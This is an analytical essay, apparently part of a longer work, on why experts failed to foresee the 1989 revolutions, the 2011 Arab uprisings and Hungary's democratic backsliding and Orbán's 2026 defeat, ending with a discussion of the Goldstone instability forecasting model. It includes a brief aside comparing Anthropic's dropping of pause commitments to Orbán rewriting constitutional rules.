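Gorbachev's restraint made protest safer, but it doesn't explain why the speed of the revolt surprised even its participants. In early 1990, a survey of East Germans included a question on this at the request of the economist Timur Kuran. About 76 percent said the revolution had taken them completely by surprise, and only 5 percent said they had expected it.

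Kuran's *Now out of Never* (1991) explains the surprise of 1989 by pointing out that people who dislike their government often pretend otherwise in public, which Kuran calls *preference falsification*. Each person who keeps quiet makes the government look stronger, which gives others a reason to keep quiet too.

Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, had already put this into mathematics. Let the government's position be 0 and the opposition's be 1. A person's private preference, *x*, lies somewhere between them, and *S* is the share of society that the person expects to side openly with the opposition. The person compares two values:

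value of supporting the government = f(1 − *S*) + N(1 − *x*)

value of supporting the opposition = F(*S*) + N(*x*)

The functions f and F measure how well each side treats its supporters, and each increases as its side grows. N measures the satisfaction of being honest, which is greater when a person's public position is closer to their private one. The model leaves out the benefit of replacing the government, because one ordinary person's choice almost never decides whether it is replaced.

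In the simplest version, the functions f, F and N each equal the number in their brackets. The opposition is then at least as attractive as the government when *S* + *x* is at least (1 − *S*) + (1 − *x*), which simplifies to *S* ≥ 1 − *x*. Someone whose private preference is 0.8 will therefore join the opposition once 20 percent of society has, and that percentage is the person's *threshold*. A complete opponent of the government (*x* = 1) will protest alone, and a complete loyalist (*x* = 0) will join only when everybody else has.

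### Ten people

Kuran's best-known example is a society of ten people. The sociologist Mark Granovetter had published the same kind of threshold model in 1978.

| Society | Thresholds (percent) | People who end up protesting |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 1 |
| B | 0, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 9 |

In society A, the person with a threshold of 0 protests alone. One protester is 10 percent of the population, and nobody else will join at 10 percent, so the protest stops there. In society B, one other person will join at 10 percent. That makes two protesters, or 20 percent, which is enough for a third person to join, then a fourth, and so on up to nine. The tenth person would join only a unanimous protest and stays at home.

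Before the protest begins, someone watching either society sees ten people going about their ordinary lives. An ordinary opinion poll would not help, because people who hide their views from their neighbours will usually hide them from a pollster too. Communist governments did run confidential surveys, but they kept the results secret. Czechoslovakia's official bulletin on public opinion carried a warning to researchers that it was not even for their "friends and acquaintances".

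Even a perfectly honest poll would not show which society was about to have a revolution. The simple formula can convert the thresholds back into private preferences. In both societies, five people prefer the opposition, four prefer the government and one is exactly in the middle, so a secret ballot would give the same result. If a more detailed poll asked how strongly people favour the opposition, from 0 to 100, the average would be 53 in society A and 54 in society B. No pollster would predict a revolution in only one of them from that difference. Telling the societies apart would require knowing each person's threshold, and people may not know their own until they face the choice.

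After a revolution, people who had kept quiet start talking about their grievances, and it becomes easy to explain why the old government had to fall. Kuran found that earlier revolutions had also surprised people and then seemed easy to explain afterward. In September 1977, 16 months before Iran's monarchy ended, a CIA study described the country as an island of stability. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, privately doubted that it would succeed. As late as December 1978, his aides were looking for a country that would take him when his French visa expired the following April.

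Kuran predicts that revolutions will go on surprising the world. This prediction is very hard to refute, because nobody can measure thresholds in advance, and afterwards one can always find a set of thresholds that fits what happened. The computer simulation in *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* gives the theory some support, since with a few refinements it produced cascades that were rare but very large. That shows that hidden preferences can produce a sudden collapse, but not that they did so in East Germany. The crowds in Leipzig at least grew as one would expect, from several thousand in late September 1989 to about 70,000 on 9 October and more than 200,000 two weeks later.

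### Why the governments did not shoot

Kuran's example has no police. Slantchev and Matush object in *The Authoritarian Wager* (2019) that most cascade models leave out the state. A crowd is easiest to disperse while it is small, so when a protest grows large under a government with reliable police, the government has usually let it grow.

Suppose a crackdown makes everyone in society B more fearful and raises each threshold by 10 points. Nobody is now willing to go first, so no protest starts. Suppose instead that protest becomes safer in society A, and every threshold above zero falls by 10 points. All ten people end up protesting, although nobody's opinion of the government has changed. Gorbachev's restraint could have had this effect in several countries at once.

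Slantchev and Matush doubt that Soviet restraint fully explains the events of 1989, because the East German and Czechoslovak police still broke up demonstrations when ordered to. They think the governments chose to stop giving those orders. In their model, a regime's supporters have little reason to take risks for it while they feel secure, so a ruler who can't repress thoroughly may do better to let the opposition march, in the hope that frightened supporters will rally. They show mathematically that this gamble can be rational, but not that anyone in East Berlin reasoned this way. In Leipzig on 9 October, local officials had thousands of armed men ready but no clear instructions from the capital, and they held back, which looks at least as much like hesitation as strategy.

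Two other communist governments did fire on protesters in 1989. China's army killed at least hundreds of people in Beijing in June, and the party stayed in power. Soviet troops had left Romania in 1958, so Gorbachev's restraint mattered less there. Ceaușescu's forces fired on demonstrators, and he fell when the army changed sides. In both countries the outcome depended on whether soldiers kept obeying orders, which was also the central question in the leading theory about the Arab world.

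### Bellin's theory of Arab regimes

In 2004 the political scientist Eva Bellin, in *The Robustness of Authoritarianism in the Middle East*, asked why democracy had spread almost everywhere except the Middle East and North Africa. Since 1972 the number of electoral democracies had nearly doubled worldwide, but in that region it had fallen from three to two, out of 21 countries. People usually blamed weak civic organisations, state-run economies, poverty, distance from other democracies, or Islam. Bellin replied that other regions with similar disadvantages had moved towards democracy anyway. In sub-Saharan Africa, 23 of 42 countries had made some kind of democratic transition between 1988 and 1994.

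Bellin argued that the region differed from others because its armies, police and intelligence services were both able and willing to crush any movement for reform. A regime can meet one of these conditions without the other. South Korea's rulers could have crushed the democracy movement in 1987 but were not willing to, while Benin's ruler was willing in 1989 but lacked the means. Four things kept Arab security forces both able and willing, and Egypt shows how those four things could change.

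| What sustains repression | Bellin's evidence for the region | Egypt before 2011 | Egypt in early February 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money for the security forces | Defence took 6.7 percent of national income, against 3.8 percent worldwide | Plentiful, with about $2 billion a year in US aid | Still there |
| Foreign support | Western governments wanted oil and help against Islamists | Strong | Weaker, as President Obama called for a transition to begin at once |
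| Officers' personal ties to the ruler | Rulers gave commands to relatives and members of their own sect | Weak | Weak |
| Few people protesting | No mass movement that united different classes | Few | Hundreds of thousands |

The third row uses Bellin's distinction between institutionalised and patrimonial armies. Officers in an institutionalised army win promotion on merit and have careers that don't depend on who is president, so they can imagine serving the next government. Officers in a patrimonial army owe their posts to the ruler's family or sect and expect to lose everything if the ruler falls. Syria, for example, once had an air force commander who could not fly a plane but was a trusted friend of the president.

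Bellin concluded that where patrimonial institutions were combined with the power to repress, "authoritarianism is likely to endure", and that foreign money and support made rapid change unlikely. For seven years nothing contradicted this. On 17 December 2010 a Tunisian fruit seller set himself on fire, and four weeks later Zine el-Abidine Ben Ali, Tunisia's president since 1987, fled the country. Egypt's generals announced on 31 January 2011 that they would not use force against the demonstrators. More than 250,000 people filled Cairo's Tahrir Square the next day, and on 11 February Hosni Mubarak resigned after nearly 30 years in power.

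### Gause's review of his own mistake

In 2005 the political scientist Gregory Gause advised the United States not to encourage democracy in the Arab world, because he considered its authoritarian allies there stable. After the uprisings, he wrote in *Why Middle East Studies Missed the Arab Spring* (2011) that he had been "spectacularly wrong" about their stability.

Gause found that most of his colleagues had assumed Arab armies would never break with their rulers. They had some grounds for this, since many presidents were former officers, rulers had set up rival forces to keep their armies in check, and the armies had helped win civil wars and suppress revolts. But scholars had also largely stopped studying the armies. An earlier generation had written about them constantly, because officers kept seizing power in the 1950s and 1960s. The long period without coups that followed supported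 the assumption, but it also made the subject seem unimportant, so few scholars were left who might have noticed the assumption weakening.

Bellin's article makes this failure harder to excuse. It lists the armies of Egypt and Tunisia, along with Turkey's, as the region's highly institutionalised exceptions. It adds that a huge crowd can push such an army towards reform, because killing thousands of people may split the army. Its example is Iran in 1979, where many soldiers refused to shoot and the chief of staff declared the army neutral. Bellin thanks Gause, among other colleagues, for comments. Specialists had the main facts seven years in advance, but mass protest seemed so unlikely that few of them asked what the Egyptian and Tunisian armies would do if it came.

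Gause then compared how armies behaved during the uprisings.

| Country | The army | What it did in 2011 | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tunisia | Fairly professional, in an overwhelmingly Sunni country | Sided with the protesters | Ben Ali fled, and elected governments ruled until the president seized wider powers in 2021 |
| Egypt | Fairly professional, in an overwhelmingly Sunni country | Sided with the protesters | Mubarak resigned, and in 2013 the army overthrew his elected successor |
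| Bahrain | Led by Sunnis in a country with a Shia majority | Suppressed the protests | The monarchy survived |
| Syria | Many officers from the Alawite sect and other minorities, in a country with a Sunni majority | Mostly fought for the regime | Civil war, and the regime's fall in December 2024 |

Officers in Bahrain and Syria could expect to lose their positions, and perhaps their lives, if the majority took over, while those in Egypt and Tunisia could expect to remain important under a new government. In Libya and Yemen, key units commanded by the rulers' relatives stayed loyal while others deserted or changed sides.

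This pattern is plausible, but Gause drew it from a handful of cases after most of them had happened, and other explanations fit them too. Bahrain had help from Saudi troops, for instance, and Egypt's generals depended on American aid. Syria was better evidence because its outcome was still open when he wrote. Gause called it an important test and wrote that Bashar al-Assad would probably keep power if the minorities stayed loyal.

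Specialists had misjudged economic reform as well as the armies. Some had expected it to create new supporters for the regimes. In Egypt and Tunisia, which went furthest with reform, it produced a few hated tycoons and an upper middle class that stayed at home or joined the revolt. Wael Ghonim, a Google executive, helped start the Egyptian protests through a Facebook page. Most specialists also thought the sense of a shared Arab identity had faded, so they studied countries one at a time and did not expect a revolt in Tunisia to spread.

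### A condition that never varied

Suppose a regime facing mass protest survives 95 percent of the time if its soldiers will shoot, and 10 percent of the time if they won't. A scholar who has studied only regimes with willing soldiers will conclude that such regimes nearly always survive. But if there is a 70 percent chance that the soldiers will shoot next time, the regime's chance of survival is 69.5 percent (0.7 × 95 + 0.3 × 10). Studying more cases with willing soldiers would not correct the mistake, and it could lead the scholar to believe that the soldiers are certain to shoot.

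A regime can also last for decades with very few tests of whether its soldiers will fire on a peaceful crowd. By 2010 Muammar al-Qaddafi had ruled Libya for 41 years and the Assad family had ruled Syria for 40, but quiet years do not show what soldiers would do. Statistical forecasts of instability have the same problem. The Syrian army killed thousands of people in the city of Hama in 1982, but it was fighting an armed Islamist revolt. Egypt had a closer test in January 1977, when riots broke out over the price of bread. By several accounts, the army would not go into the streets until President Sadat restored the subsidies. If so, its obedience had been conditional for more than 30 years by 2011.

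When past cases can't help, one can still ask who controls the condition and what they would gain by changing it. The analysts of 1988 already had most of the answer, since they had listed what Gorbachev would lose by invading. Someone studying Egypt in 2010 could have asked what its generals would lose if Mubarak went. Many of the generals also disliked the prospect of his son Gamal, who had never served as an officer, succeeding him. This method would have suggested that neither Soviet intervention nor the Egyptian army's loyalty was certain. It would not have predicted when people would rebel, because that depended on thresholds nobody could observe.

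### What survived

Events in 2011 supported parts of the old theory. Gause counted seven major Arab oil exporters (Algeria, Iraq, Kuwait, Libya, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates), and only Libya's government faced a serious challenge that year. The others spent heavily on salaries, subsidies and new state jobs. In February and March alone, the Saudi king announced more than $100 billion of new spending.

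Gause added that oil protects a regime "at least when oil prices are high". The price collapsed in 2014, and Algeria's government ran down its savings. In April 2019, after weeks of mass protests, the Algerian army forced out President Abdelaziz Bouteflika. The generals kept most of their power, so the theory failed only partly, and under a condition Gause had stated in advance.

No Arab monarch lost his throne in the uprisings, while presidents fell in Tunisia, Egypt, Libya and Yemen. It is hard to know how much monarchy itself helped. Six of the eight Arab monarchies are Gulf states with oil or gas, and Saudi troops helped protect one of them, Bahrain. The other two, Jordan and Morocco, have little oil, but the Gulf monarchies promised them $5 billion.

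For 13 years, Syria seemed to have passed Gause's test. Tens of thousands of mostly Sunni soldiers deserted, but the core of the officer corps stayed loyal. The Arab League readmitted Syria in May 2023 because many of its members had decided that Assad would stay in power. On 27 November 2024, rebels launched an offensive towards Aleppo. The army barely fought, and Assad fled to Moscow on 8 December.

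The officers were still Alawites who had a lot to fear from a Sunni victory, but the regime's money and foreign support had dwindled. The Syrian pound had lost more than 99 percent of its value since 2011, leaving soldiers with almost worthless pay, and Assad offered them a 50 percent rise only days before he fell. Fighters from Iran and the Lebanese group Hezbollah had helped keep him in power, as had Russian air strikes from 2015. By late 2024 Russia was busy in Ukraine, and Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah.

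Assad's fall therefore fits Bellin's longer list better than the lesson many people drew from 2011, that an army will stand by a ruler from its own minority. It also resembles the collapses of 1989. Anyone who took Assad's survival up to 2023 as proof of his strength was relying on a period when foreign powers had always rescued him.

### Whether it was ever a forecast

Some specialists reply that they were explaining why Arab autocrats had lasted so remarkably long, not forecasting that they would survive. Howard and Walters (2014), in *Explaining the Unexpected*, accept that scholars can't be expected to predict revolutions. But they argue that the profession was badly prepared in both 1989 and 2011 because researchers were habitually preoccupied with how far each region fell short of Western democracy.

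The political scientist Marc Lynch defended the profession in Good Authority's *Explaining the Arab uprisings* (2014). Lynch pointed out that scholars had written a great deal about strikes, protests and new media in Egypt, and argued that their mistake was overestimating the regimes' ability to withstand this pressure. He also cited Bellin's view that the return of authoritarian rule after 2011 had at least partly vindicated the older research.

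The reply is right about timing. If Kuran is even roughly correct, nobody could have known that the revolt would come in January 2011. But anyone who explains why a regime lasts is also making a conditional forecast that it will keep lasting while those causes remain. Bellin wrote about what was likely to endure, and Gause gave the US government advice that made sense only if the regimes survived. It is fair to ask such scholars to state their conditions and keep checking whether they hold. Bellin stated hers, but by Gause's account the profession had mostly stopped checking.

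Whether the return of authoritarian rule vindicates the theory depends on what one had expected to last. In Egypt, the army abandoned Mubarak in 2011 and overthrew the elected president, Mohamed Morsi, in 2013. Its former commander, Abdel Fattah el-Sisi, became president in 2014. Someone who had predicted that the army would dominate Egypt was right, but a private understanding with Mubarak's family became worthless, much as Russian bonds did when the Bolshevik government repudiated the tsarist debt in 1918.

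Lynch suggests that the mistake of 2011 may have grown out of an earlier one. In the 1990s and early 2000s, many specialists wrote hopefully about Arab democratic transitions that never happened, and in 2006 the political scientist Lisa Anderson criticised them severely for it. By then many had turned to studying why autocrats survive, and they were still doing so when the uprisings began.

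## Democracy expected to hold: Hungary inside the European Union

After communism collapsed in Eastern Europe, many specialists came to expect the new democracies to last. Their main reason was the European Union, which admitted only democracies and which most countries in the region wanted to join. Hungary joined in 2004 and looked like one of the most secure of these democracies. In 2020 Freedom House, an American organisation that rates countries' political freedom, stopped classing Hungary as a democracy.

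### The theory of conditionality

*Conditionality* means offering a country something it wants in return for reforms. In June 1993 EU leaders agreed on the Copenhagen criteria for membership, which required applicants to have stable institutions that guaranteed democracy, the rule of law, human rights and the protection of minorities. Applicants also needed a competitive market economy and officials capable of applying the whole body of EU law.

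This explains why a government would reform before it joined, but the reforms also had to last afterwards. Dawson, Herman and Ananda explain in *The EU didn't foresee autocratisation in Central and Eastern Europe* that European officials assumed that once a country had fair elections and independent courts, its people would gradually come to value tolerance and other democratic habits.

Hungary seemed to confirm this. Voters removed the government in 1994, 1998 and 2002, and each time it left office peacefully. Viktor Orbán, prime minister since 1998, led the government that lost in 2002. *Hungary's Slide toward Autocracy* (Haglund, Schulze and Vangelov, 2022) recalls that European institutions judged Hungary's progress satisfactory throughout its accession. Scholars agreed that Hungary was a prime example of a consolidated democracy, one secure enough to survive a crisis. But the EU mostly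 checked formal compliance, such as whether countries had passed the required laws, and paid less attention to how their politicians behaved.

### Why nothing had gone wrong by 2010

Levitz and Pop-Eleches (2010), in *Why No Backsliding?*, asked why the EU's new post-communist members had not undone their reforms after joining, even though the EU could no longer threaten to keep them out. They combined cross-country statistics with expert interviews and opinion surveys, and found at most a slowdown in reform.

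They argued that other ties had made up for the lost incentive. The new members depended more on EU aid and trade, which gave the EU a different kind of leverage. Politicians and ordinary people also had more contact with the West. Opportunities to work and travel abroad seemed to go with higher expectations of government and more involvement in politics.

This was a reasonable reading of a short period. Eight of the countries had been members for about five years, and Bulgaria and Romania for less. In Hungary, no government since accession had held enough seats to change the constitution by itself. Orbán's party won enough seats to do so in April 2010, the same year the study appeared.

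### From 53 percent of the vote to a new constitution

The Socialist government was deeply unpopular by the 2010 election. In 2006 a recording had leaked in which the prime minister admitted lying to voters, and the 2008 financial crisis had hit Hungary hard. Orbán's party, Fidesz, and its small Christian Democratic ally won about 53 percent of the party-list vote and 263 of the 386 seats, or 68 percent.

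The extra seats came from an electoral system that Hungary had adopted in 1989 to produce stable governments. Voters chose 176 members of parliament in individual constituencies and the rest through party lists. Fidesz won 173 of the constituencies because it led almost everywhere against divided opponents.

Hungary had a single chamber of parliament, and two-thirds of its members could amend the constitution without a referendum. A Socialist-led coalition had held a majority of that size from 1994 to 1998 and used it cautiously. In 1995 it added a rule that four-fifths of members had to agree on the procedure for drafting a new constitution. But two-thirds of members could repeal that rule, and Fidesz did so within months of taking office. The restraint of the people in power had protected the constitution in the 1990s, and later governments were not required to show the same restraint.

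Fidesz then drafted a new constitution within its own parliamentary group, passed it in April 2011 and brought it into force in January 2012. Benaidja and Bakchiche (2026) note in *Why Does Backsliding Depth Vary?* that the Venice Commission, which advises European governments on constitutional law, criticised the speed of the process and the lack of public consultation. The 2010 election had been an ordinary change of administration, but it had become a regime change by 2012 because the winners had replaced the governing rules.

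### Courts, media and elections

The Constitutional Court had been one of the strongest in post-communist Europe. Fidesz expanded it from 11 judges to 15 and took away its power to review laws on taxes and the budget. When the court struck down some of the new constitution's transitional provisions, the government wrote them into the constitution itself with an amendment in March 2013. The same amendment barred the court from reviewing the substance of constitutional amendments.

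In 2011 Fidesz also lowered the retirement age for judges to 62, which forced many senior judges out. The EU's Court of Justice found this unlawful in 2012, but by then the government had filled many of the posts. Human Rights Watch's *Hungary* (2026) adds that in 2013 the government lifted the age limit so that five Constitutional Court judges it favoured could stay.

A 2010 law put broadcasting under a Media Council made up entirely of Fidesz appointees. Business owners friendly to the government bought private outlets, and in 2018 they combined about 500 outlets under one foundation. The government exempted the merger from competition review.

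The electoral law of 2011 cut parliament to 199 seats. Voters filled 106 of them in constituencies, where the candidate with the most votes won in a single round, and the other 93 through party lists. According to *How Viktor Orbán Loses* (Scheppele, 2026), some rural constituencies had as few as 30,000 voters and some urban ones as many as 90,000, which helped Fidesz because its support was mostly rural.

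Even with equal constituencies, this system greatly favours the largest party. Suppose one party has 45 percent of the vote everywhere and two rivals have 27.5 percent each. The first party wins all 106 constituencies and, if the list seats are proportional, 42 of the other 93, which gives it 74 percent of parliament. If the rivals unite and keep all their voters, they win every constituency and the first party has only its 42 list seats. Real results are less extreme because support varies from place to place.

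| Election | Winner | Share of list vote | Share of seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 (old electoral law) | Fidesz | 53% | 68% |
| 2014 | Fidesz | 45% | 67% |
| 2018 | Fidesz | 49% | 67% |
| 2022 | Fidesz | 54% | 68% |
| 2026 | Tisza | 53% | 71% |

V-Dem, a research project that uses expert ratings to measure democracy, scores countries from 0 to 1 on its Liberal Democracy Index. Benaidja and Bakchiche give Hungary's score as 0.76 in 2010, 0.54 in 2014 and 0.44 in 2022. More than two-thirds of that fall came in Orbán's first four years. V-Dem re-estimates its scores every year, so the numbers differ somewhat between editions.

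### Why the EU did not stop it

The EU's main sanction against a member that abandons democracy is Article 7 of its founding treaty. Four-fifths of member states can declare a clear risk of a serious breach, but the declaration carries no penalty. The EU can suspend a country's voting rights only after the leaders of all the other members agree that a serious and persistent breach exists.

If each of 26 other governments were 95 percent likely to agree to suspend a member's voting rights, and they decided independently, the chance that all of them would agree is about 26 percent. If one of them is a committed ally of that member, the chance is zero. From 2015 Orbán had such an ally in Poland, where the Law and Justice party was also weakening the courts. The EU opened proceedings against Poland in December 2017 and against Hungary in September 2018, but each government could count on the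 other's veto, so neither lost its voting rights.

For years, many European leaders did not want to punish Orbán, so the unanimity rule was only part of the problem. Kelemen (2026), in *How Hungary Escaped Electoral Autocracy*, blames the European People's Party, an alliance of centre-right parties to which Fidesz belonged until 2021. Angela Merkel, the German chancellor, led its largest member party and worked to block serious sanctions.

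Hungary received more EU money per person than any other member, and Orbán used it to reward his supporters. Levitz and Pop-Eleches had expected dependence on aid to restrain governments. Dependence can restrain a government only if the donor is willing to withhold the aid, and until the end of 2022 the EU mostly wasn't. By then Merkel had retired, and a new regulation allowed member states to suspend funds without unanimity.

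### Why the commitment failed

The EU could offer membership as a reward only once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government values membership at 100 and would gain 10 by packing the courts. If packing them carries a 30 percent chance of being refused membership, an applicant expects to lose 30 and leaves the courts alone. Once the government has joined, the EU has no procedure for expelling it. If the worst penalty is a loss of 30, and the need for unanimity makes the chance of that penalty only 5 percent, the government expects to lose 1.5 and packs the courts.

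The weaker incentive mattered more because judges and the opposition in parliament could no longer stop Orbán. His majority could rewrite the rules meant to restrain it, including the rule about who could write a constitution.

Poland's experience suggests how much the power to change the constitution mattered. Law and Justice came to office in 2015 with 38 percent of the vote and 51 percent of the seats, too few to change the constitution. It still captured the Constitutional Tribunal and public broadcasting, so a government could do serious damage with an ordinary majority. But the party couldn't redesign the whole system, and it lost power after the October 2023 election. Two countries are too few to separate the effect of a constitutional majority from other differences, such as Poland's directly elected president with a strong veto.

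In 2011 a credible threat to withhold billions of euros might have deterred Orbán. By 2022 he had much more to lose from complying, because independent courts and prosecutors could have exposed years of corruption. Hungary passed some reforms on paper, and the European Commission released part of the money.

Like Orbán, Anthropic could rewrite the rules that bound it, and in February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Orbán had to win that power at an election, but Anthropic had it from the start.

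### What scholars had been reading

Viviane Reding, a member of the European Commission when Orbán took power, later said that "no one could imagine" a member state turning autocratic. Dawson and colleagues wanted to know whether political science had encouraged this confidence. They analysed 500 papers on the region, published from 2000 to 2015 in leading journals of political science and post-communist studies.

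Overall, about 40 percent of the papers in the sample reached positive conclusions and 34 percent reached negative ones. But papers about EU accession were 19 percentage points more likely to be positive, and they received 25 more citations on average. Papers about civil society, including minority rights and social movements, were 17 points more likely to be negative and received 18 fewer citations. Researchers who assumed that politicians respond rationally to institutional incentives were also less likely to reach negative conclusions. In 2006, at the height of enlargement, such work made up 61 percent of the sample.

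Anyone who read the most-cited papers would therefore have thought the field more confident than it was. The neglected papers had not necessarily predicted Orbán's rule, since a study can reach pessimistic conclusions about minority rights without forecasting the end of fair elections. The accession papers may also have been widely cited simply because enlargement was the major event of the decade. Many of their positive conclusions, like those of Levitz and Pop-Eleches, were correct when they were written.

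One warning sign was clearly visible. Anghel and Jones (2024) point out in *What Went Wrong in Hungary* that the country's political leaders never agreed on a new democratic constitution after communism. They heavily amended the old one instead, and under the amended version a single election could give one party control of everything in the constitution.

### Orbán's defeat

By 2022 Orbán had won four elections in a row, and many experts expected him to stay. In February 2024, after a scandal over a presidential pardon in a child-abuse case, Péter Magyar, a Fidesz insider, broke with the party. He took over Tisza, a little-known party, and spent much of the next two years in the countryside, sometimes visiting six or eight villages a day. Most of the smaller opposition parties withdrew to avoid splitting the vote.

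On 12 April 2026, with turnout at 79 percent, Tisza won 53.2 percent of the list vote and 141 of the 199 seats. Fidesz won 38.6 percent and 52 seats, and Orbán conceded that night. Sadurski (2026), in *Magyar's Constitutional Moment*, calls the result a mirror image of 2022, when Fidesz won two-thirds of the seats with a similar share of the vote.

Kelemen thinks the suspended EU funds helped to defeat Orbán by slowing the economy and leaving his network of supporters short of money. High inflation had also hurt living standards, and it is hard to say how much the missing funds added to the damage. If Kelemen is right, aid did eventually give the EU the leverage that Levitz and Pop-Eleches described, but that leverage worked through Hungarian voters and took more than three years.

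Magyar's rallies may have worked partly as Kuran's theory of hidden preferences suggests. Scheppele writes that they grew as people realised how many others wanted change. But unlike the revolutions of 1989, this defeat could be seen coming, because Hungary still had independent pollsters, who showed Tisza clearly ahead. The ballot was also secret, so nobody had to risk being the first to protest.

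### Predictions that Orbán's system would last

Scheppele argued in *How Viktor Orbán Wins* (2022) that autocrats can use legislative majorities to neutralise the opposition, whatever strategy it adopts, but in 2026 one strategy worked. Scheppele now says that the electoral law contained a tipping point, beyond which the bonus seats would go to any party that won enough of the countryside. Orbán had made a similar mistake when, according to Kelemen, he designed the law on the assumption that his opponents would always be divided. Uniting was not enough by itself, since the main opposition parties ran as a single alliance in 2022 and still lost heavily. The law helped Fidesz only while Fidesz won more votes than any other party, which it did in three elections under the new law before losing in 2026.

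Benaidja and Bakchiche make the most formal case for lasting entrenchment. In their theory, once a government's constitutional power passes a threshold, ordinary elections can hardly reverse what it has done. They write that by 2022 the opposition believed it needed a lead of about 15 percentage points just to win a majority. Tisza led by 14.6 points and won 41 seats more than a majority requires.

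Their article acknowledges Orbán's defeat but presents it as support for the theory, because a new government would need a constitutional majority to dismantle his system and was extremely unlikely to have one. But Tisza had won a constitutional majority in April. The theory still helps explain why Orbán's changes were harder to undo than Poland's. However, if a government's survival and its landslide defeat both count as confirmation, the theory can't predict how long such a government will last.

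A more cautious forecast also failed quickly. *Can Péter Magyar Restore Hungary's Democracy?* (Scheppele, 2026), published in July, predicted that President Tamás Sulyok, whom Fidesz had put in office, and the Constitutional Court would stall the most important reforms. By the end of June, parliament had limited prime ministers to eight years in office, counting years already served, which bars Orbán from returning (OSW, *Nowelizacja Konstytucji Węgier*, 2026). On 13 July it passed another amendment, which removed Sulyok and set a retirement age of 70 for Constitutional Court judges. The court's president, Péter Polt, a founding member of Fidesz, had already reached that age.

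Sulyok signed the amendment that ended his own term, saying that respect for the letter of the law had left him no choice (The Irish Times, *Hungary's president steps down after new government passes constitutional amendment*, 2026). Orbán's 2013 ban on reviewing the substance of constitutional amendments now helped Magyar.

### What remains of Orbán's system

Magyar has restored some checks on power by the same means Orbán used to remove them. Human Rights Watch objected that the public had only five days to comment on the July amendment, and compared the new age limit to the one Fidesz imposed on judges in 2011. Two weeks after the vote, parliament rushed Tisza's candidate onto the Constitutional Court, which drew similar criticism (HRT, *Magyarova Tisza u "žurbi" imenovala novog suca ustavnog suda*, 2026). *Magyar's Rule of Law Chainsaw Risks Cutting Down the Roots* (Jaraczewski, 2026)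 calls the removals "a perilous but necessary adventure". Orbán's appointees could have obstructed an elected government for years if they had stayed, but removing them by amendment confirms that any party with two-thirds of the seats can remove officials who oppose it.

Some of those appointees' terms outlast the current parliament. Scheppele describes a Fiscal Council whose three members were all chosen under Orbán and have terms ending in 2029, 2031 and 2034. Parliament can't pass a budget without the council's consent, and if there is no budget by 31 March, the president can call new elections. Sulyok's departure makes that power much less dangerous, since Tisza's majority can choose the next president, but the council could still delay a budget.

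The public finances are a harder constraint because parliament can't fix them by passing an amendment. The new government inherited a deficit that Scheppele puts at 6.8 percent of national income, compared with the 5 percent Orbán's government had projected. In May the new government reached an agreement with the EU to release €16.4 billion in return for reforms to the courts and anti-corruption rules. Conditionality appears to be working again, although the government had already promised voters most of those reforms.

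Magyar also wants a new constitution, and in early December 2026 he announced a public consultation on how to write it (Pester Lloyd, *Magyar kündigt gesellschaftliche Debatte über neue Verfassung an*, 2026). A referendum could give the new constitution the broad approval that Orbán's lacked. But Máté, writing in a pro-Fidesz newspaper, warns that Tisza's supporters alone could not make the vote valid (*Ráéghet az alkotmányozás ígérete Magyar Péterékre*, 2026). The present rules require more than half of all registered voters, about 4.1 million people, to take part, and Tisza won 3.4 million votes in April. The government could use its majority to lower the requirement, but that would take away some of the legitimacy it wants from the vote.

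The electoral law may matter most in the long run. In an ECPS interview, *Prof. Scheppele's Three Priorities for Hungary*, Scheppele names it as one of three things the new government urgently needs to reform. As long as the law stays in force, Fidesz could return to power by repeating its 2014 result, when it won two-thirds of the seats with 45 percent of the vote. It could then repeal the limit that keeps Orbán from becoming prime minister.

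## How often political forecasts break, and what that says about AI

Eastern Europe, the Arab world and Hungary are useful cases because a respected theory failed in each, but cases chosen for that reason can't show how often such theories fail. Someone could collect just as many successes. Most experts expected the Saudi monarchy and the Chinese Communist Party to outlast the 2010s, for instance, and both did. Finding a failure rate requires picking a set of forecasts without looking at how they turned out, then counting the hits as well as the misses.

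### A model with four variables

In *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (2010), Goldstone, Bates and colleagues tried to identify countries that would become unstable two years later. They worked for the Political Instability Task Force, which the CIA funds. They defined instability as civil war, mass killing by a government, state collapse or a sharp turn towards authoritarian rule, and found 141 episodes between 1955 and 2003.

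The researchers borrowed a method used to study rare diseases, which compares patients with similar healthy people. They matched each of 117 outbreaks of instability with three countries from the same region and year that had stayed stable, then looked for differences two years before the outbreak. After trying many variables, they kept four.

| Variable | Comparison | Odds of instability |
|---|---|---|
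| Type of government | A partial democracy divided into hostile factions, against a full autocracy | 37 times higher |
| Neighbours | Four or more neighbours with armed conflicts, against three or fewer | 22 times higher |
| Infant mortality | A country at the 75th percentile, against one at the 25th | 6.6 times higher |
| Discrimination | A state that discriminates heavily against a minority, against one that does not | 1.9 times higher |

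These estimates are rough. The 95 percent confidence interval for the effect of neighbours runs from 3 to 142. The model was simpler than Goldstone and colleagues had expected. They had thought they would need many variables and separate models for different kinds of instability. Ethnic diversity, oil exports and inequality added nothing once the model included the four variables, and neural networks did little better.

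To test the model, they ranked the world's countries by risk for each year from 1995 to 2004, using only earlier data to set the weight of each variable. During that decade 21 stable countries became unstable. Eighteen of them, or 85.7 percent, had been in the riskiest fifth of the ranking two years before.

The ranking is impressive, but it doesn't allow confident predictions about any one country. The riskiest fifth also included 233 cases in which a country stayed stable that year, so a country in that group had about a 7 percent chance of an outbreak (18 in 251), compared with 0.3 percent for the rest (3 in 995). Predicting stability for every country in every year would have been right 98 percent of the time but missed all 21 outbreaks.

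The test was also easier than it looks. Goldstone and colleagues set the weights using earlier data, but they had chosen the four variables using data that ran to 2003, so they already knew about most of the outbreaks they were trying to predict. Only four of the 21 outbreaks, added in a later update, were new to them. Three of those four were in the riskiest fifth, which is encouraging, but four cases are too few to prove much.

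The model's definition of instability also leaves out much of what surprised people in Eastern Europe. Peaceful transitions to democracy don't count, which excludes most of the revolutions of 1989. A turn towards authoritarian rule usually counts only if a country drops at least six points on a 21-point scale within three years, so slow democratic erosion like Hungary's may not count.

### The next ten years

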